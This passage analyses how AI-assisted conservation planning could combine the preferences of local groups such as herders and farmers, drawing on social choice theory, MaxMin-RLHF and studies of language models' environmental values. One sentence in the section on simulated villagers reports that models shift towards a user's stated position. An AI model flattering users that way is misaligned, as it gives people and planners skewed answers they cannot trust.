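Silvestro and colleagues worry about "elite capture", in which the people who are easiest to reach or most comfortable with computers dominate the feedback. The first version of their proposal, *Reconciling top-down conservation priorities with bottom-up local needs* (Silvestro, Goria and Antonelli), had no rule for combining the views of groups that disagree, but the revision discusses two.

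One is to give each group an equity weight, with higher weights for vulnerable groups or those that conservation has displaced in the past. The other is to choose the plan that gives the worst-served group the highest score. An invented example shows how they differ:

| | Plan P | Plan Q |
|---|---|---|
| Guesthouse owners | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Crop farmers | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Herders | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.57 |
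| Lowest score | 0.1 | 0.5 |

P has the higher average, although it leaves the herders with almost nothing. If the herders' score has a weight of w and the others have a weight of 1, the totals are 1.8 + 0.1w for P and 1.2 + 0.5w for Q, so Q wins when w is above 1.5. Q also wins under the worst-off rule, which doesn't use weights.

Silvestro and colleagues prefer the worst-off rule because even a weighted average can produce a compromise that satisfies nobody. The rule would make the agent search among thousands of possible plans for one that every group can tolerate.

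Suppose that honey gatherers also use the forest for two months each year, but nobody had listed them. They would score 0.7 under P and 0 under Q. Including them makes the lowest score 0.1 for P and 0 for Q, so the worst-off rule now favours P. Planners who don't know about the gatherers will choose Q, which leaves the gatherers with nothing, and will believe that they have protected the worst-off group. No aggregation rule can correct this omission, even one with an equity weight, because the gatherers have no score to include.

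The worst-off rule has difficulties even when the list is complete. It compares one group's score with another's, but paired choices show only the differences between a group's own scores. If the program added 1 to both of the herders' scores, its predictions of their choices would stay the same, but the lowest scores would become 0.9 for P and 0.6 for Q, and the rule would select P. Planners therefore need a common scale. They could set each group's worst plan to 0 and its best to 1, but this would give a guesthouse owner's loss of a view the same weight as a herder's loss of the only dry-season pasture.

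Groups can also exaggerate. If the crop farmers prefer P and know the rule, they can report 0 for Q instead of 0.6. The lowest score for Q is then 0, below the herders' 0.1 for P, so the farmers get P. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar trick with averages. Someone who would rate an answer 3, and expects two others to rate it 6, can pull the average down from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. Using the median, or middle rating, prevents this, because the median stays at 6. But the median in the table is 0.9 for P and 0.6 for Q, so the median rule, though harder to manipulate, would choose P regardless of the herders' low score.

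Group size makes no difference under the worst-off rule, so five families can outweigh five thousand. Some people will think that is right if the five families would lose their homes, but few will if they would only lose a shortcut.

### Why one score fails a minority

The worst-off rule comes from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that a single learned reward can't serve a distinctive minority well. The gap between what such a group could have had and what it gets is at least proportional to

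ε × (1 − η)

where ε measures how much the group's preferences differ from everyone else's and η is the group's share of the feedback. The gap grows as the group becomes more unusual or smaller. Collecting more answers in the same proportions doesn't remove it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a single reward model on choices from two groups with different tastes in chatbot answers, and varied each group's share of the choices. The table shows how often the model correctly predicted which of two answers a member of each group would prefer.

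| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Once one group outnumbered the other by two to one, the model predicted the minority's choices slightly less accurately than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. In a valley with ten farmers for every herder, a single reward for both groups might predict the herders' choices just as poorly.

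Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy begins by sorting people into groups. Their program starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats. In their test, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. It then trains the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group the chatbot currently serves worst.

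The measure was how often a judge preferred the trained chatbot's answers to those of the original. For one pair of groups, the new method won 57.5% of the time when judged by the majority's preferences and 60% when judged by the minority's. A single reward trained on ten majority members for each minority member won 55.1% and 45.1%, so the new method raised the minority's win rate by about 15 percentage points without lowering the majority's.

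These figures are weaker evidence for land than they appear. GPT-4 simulated the people in both groups and also judged the answers, on only 50 test questions. The program also had to be given the number of groups in advance, which was two. If there had really been three, it might have put the herders in with the farmers. CAPTAIN would take its groups from an earlier search for stakeholders, which avoids this problem but depends on how good the search was.

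Some preferences about text are also easier to reconcile than claims on land. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted film reviews to be positive and the other wanted them to be short, and a review can be both. But a hillside can't be fenced off for young trees and open to goats in the same month, so raising the herders' score may lower another group's score much more than it would with reviews.

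Conitzer and colleagues make the more general case for social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. They give an example in which 23 people rank three options:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Suppose people rank three reserves, A, B and C. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. An instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. In paired votes, most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the preferences form a cycle. The ranked-pairs method drops the narrowest of these majorities, A over B, and B wins.

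So each reserve can win under a reasonable rule, even if nobody changes their vote. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of plausible conditions unless it always follows one person's preferences. Planners have to give up one of the conditions, and they can at least say which. Publishing the rule before anyone votes would also help, because nobody could then choose it to get the result they want.

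Equity weights also abandon the principle that everyone's vote counts equally. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether that principle should apply to AI, and mention giving more weight to people with more experience. In a conservation plan, weighting by experience could counteract an equity weight, since a professional ecologist could claim extra votes for experience and a displaced herder could claim them for equity.

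### Language models in place of villagers

Before asking real people, Silvestro and colleagues would test the system on language models playing villagers and officials. They want to learn which kind of feedback works best, how much of it would change a plan, and how the program handles contradictory answers. This would let them find faults without taking up villagers' time with workshops on software that doesn't work yet.

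They warn that simulated answers must never replace real ones. A language model has none of the villagers' authority or experience, and its training data contain little Indigenous knowledge. A simulated workshop is far cheaper than a real one, so an agency short of money may be tempted to run only the simulation.

Several studies have compared the environmental values of language models with those of people. Jaung's *Does artificial intelligence care about nature more than we do?* summarises a forthcoming journal article that used choice experiments from 21 countries. In these experiments, people choose between options with different environmental benefits and costs, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much people would pay for cleaner air or more wildlife. Jaung gave the same choices to three open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. All three models' choices implied a higher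 value for nature than people's did, and the gap was largest in Western countries. The value was especially high for nature that nobody uses. Jaung warns that policies based on such values could hurt small-scale fishers, farmers and people who depend on forests.

In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models questions from a German government survey. Nineteen scored above the average German on both emotional concern about the environment and beliefs about it, and only four scored below on both. But 22 of the 31 were within one standard deviation of the German average, so many Germans would have given similar answers. When asked what a tonne of carbon dioxide costs society, most models gave estimates between 50 and 200 euros, below the German environment agency's estimate of 300.

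Other results also suggest that models don't consistently favour the environment more than people do. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compared how people and six models chose a flight. People chose the most eco-friendly one 28% of the time. Two models chose it about half the time, and the other four chose it between 0 and 17% of the time. The error differs between models and between questions, so planners can't correct it by subtracting a fixed amount from the weight a model gives to nature.

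A lack of variety may be a worse problem for a simulated village. Li and Yu (2026), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, gave models investor surveys about environmental and social issues. The models' preferences were highly uniform, while the investors disagreed with one another. A program will not find the worst-served group if the simulated villagers all think alike. Telling each model whom to play may restore some variety, but Kunkel and colleagues found that models also shift towards the user's stated position. A simulated herder might therefore agree too readily with a planner who had mentioned working for a conservation charity.

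Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, gave a small Llama model eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs, and asked it to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability. Park tested the model before and after the training that makes it follow instructions and the developer's values. Before this training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of runs and customers first in 8%. Afterwards, the figures were 28% and 42%. The developer's training had changed the model's priorities, and a company using the model would inherit the new ones.

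The training also made the model less likely to change its choices under pressure. In a separate test of choices between two options, Park added pressures such as a looming bankruptcy. These reversed the model's usual choice in 67% of cases before the training and in 9% afterwards. A simulated herder should answer differently in a drought than in a good year, but a model this rigid might give the same answer in both.

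Most of these studies used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and none tested a model as a stand-in for a particular village. Researchers could test this by showing the same pairs of plans to herders and to models playing the herders, then checking whether the models identified the plans that the herders would refuse. A more capable model would probably do better, but it still couldn't give permission on the herders' behalf.

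### Refusals, and species that nobody local wants

In the combined reward, a large enough gain can outweigh any loss. Suppose a community refuses to let its sacred grove become part of a reserve. The program records the refusal as −10 in R_human, and α is 2, so the penalty is 20. A plan that includes the grove will still win if it saves at least 21 more species. A bigger penalty would only raise the number of species needed, but where a community has a right to refuse, no number of species should override the refusal.

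Before the program starts to search, planners can respect a refusal by removing every plan that takes the grove. The worst-off rule alone doesn't exclude refused plans, because it picks the plan whose lowest score is highest, even if some community has refused every plan on the list. The list should therefore include the option of creating no reserve. Somebody also has to decide who may refuse and over which land, because if everyone had a veto, a mining company could block a reserve as easily as a village could.

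Conservationists have the opposite worry, that local people will vote against protecting wildlife. Suppose a reserve would save 30 species, but villagers give it a score of 2 and give having no reserve a score of 10. The program will drop the reserve if α is above 3.75. Silvestro and colleagues think that local projects can miss globally threatened species, fail to connect with one another, and favour places that are easy to reach. War, displacement or severe poverty may also have weakened the institutions a community needs to manage its land. But they also cite research that found less deforestation on Indigenous lands across the tropics, so it would be wrong to assume that local control is bad for forests.

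People's judgements of a reserve also depend on what they are offered. Silvestro and colleagues expect communities to want something in return for accepting restrictions, such as a share of tourist revenue, payment for protecting a river's source, or stronger property rights. A survey that shows people only the boundaries will record opposition that a good offer might have removed. But a very poor family may accept a bad offer, so a high score after payment doesn't prove that the deal was fair.

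Planners can also protect species with a fixed limit, such as requiring every plan to cover at least a tenth of each species' range. With limits on both sides, there may be no plan that meets them all. The program would then report that it had found none, and the agency and the community would have to negotiate over money or boundaries, or openly accept that a species will lose its habitat. With a weighted sum, the program always produces a plan, so the people in charge may never notice that they have overridden anyone.

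### Agents that avoid harming other people's prospects

All these methods need people to answer questions. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari and colleagues describe a different approach, in which a learning agent receives a lower reward if its actions leave others less able to achieve their own goals later. The agent doesn't need to know exactly what those goals are, because it can consider a range of possible ones.

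Suppose herders use a northern pasture in the wet season and a southern one in the dry season, and their prospects are worth 10. A reserve in the south would be worth 50 to the agent but would cut the herders' prospects to 2, because no other pasture stays green. A reserve in the north would be worth 46 and leave the herders with 8. If the agent subtracts their full loss, the south scores 50 − 8 = 42 and the north scores 46 − 2 = 44, so it chooses the north even if no herder had come to a workshop.

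But the simulation has to include the herders, and CAPTAIN currently represents human activity only as disturbance. Someone would have to add people who move, graze livestock and gather, and could add only those they knew about, so the honey gatherers would be missing again. The weight on other people's prospects also has the same function as α. In this example, the agent chooses the south if that weight reduces the herders' loss to less than two-thirds of its full value.

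Measuring harm against the present situation also protects people who are doing well now. The method would count a reserve as harming an illegal logger, who would lose prospects, but not a landless family that had never been allowed into the forest. It is probably most useful for warning planners, before they settle on a reserve's boundaries, that the reserve would cut off somebody's only dry-season pasture.

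### Publishing several maps

Map-makers could also publish a separate map for each judgement instead of combining them. Fesenmyer and colleagues did something similar when they recalculated the area available for new forest under several definitions. A conservation agency could run its program with each combination of three definitions of forest and two sets of costs, then overlay the six maps. Parcels selected on all six are priorities under every combination. If a parcel is selected on only one map, its priority depends on a judgement that the people who use it may want to dispute, so the agency should visit them first.

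A second map that classes shaded coffee as farmland would give the coffee grower useful evidence that the first map's "forest" is a matter of definition, but the agency would have to present the maps with equal prominence. Even then, agreement between them can mislead. All six maps may select the honey gatherers' forest if none of them includes the gatherers' losses.

Although several maps can exist side by side, a piece of land can have only one set of rules at a time. Conitzer and colleagues compare the problem to a group of friends who can't agree on a restaurant. Just as the friends can eat in different places, groups with different values might each have their own AI system. But a national government may need a single system for all its citizens. Likewise, an importer has to accept or reject the coffee, and the herders' pasture is either open or closed in March.

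### Leaving the choice to a political body

A parliament, a local council or a citizens' assembly could make the choice that the maps leave open. An elected body has an authority that software engineers lack, and voters can remove its members. It can also ask the herders why they object or offer them a different pasture, which no aggregation rule can do. Conitzer and colleagues discuss how to choose representatives when it is impossible to ask everyone. Organisers can draw a representative sample, let people elect delegates, or let each person pass their vote to someone they trust. Silvestro and colleagues also leave room for such a body, since their program could return several acceptable plans for people to debate.

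Political bodies also overlook people, as Rajasthan's government did in its solar policy. A small group of herders may lose every vote in a council that represents the whole district fairly. The worst-off rule would at least give the herders' score some influence, if somebody had listed them.

Politicians can't make every choice in a map either. The EU's legislators defined forest, but the Commission's map-makers still had to choose datasets and thresholds. Legislators could set the main definitions, the refusals that planners must respect and the minimum protection for each species. The planners could then report which groups lose under each plan, and at what value of α the preferred plan changes. If the herders keep their pasture only when α is above 2, the council has to say in public whether α is above that value.
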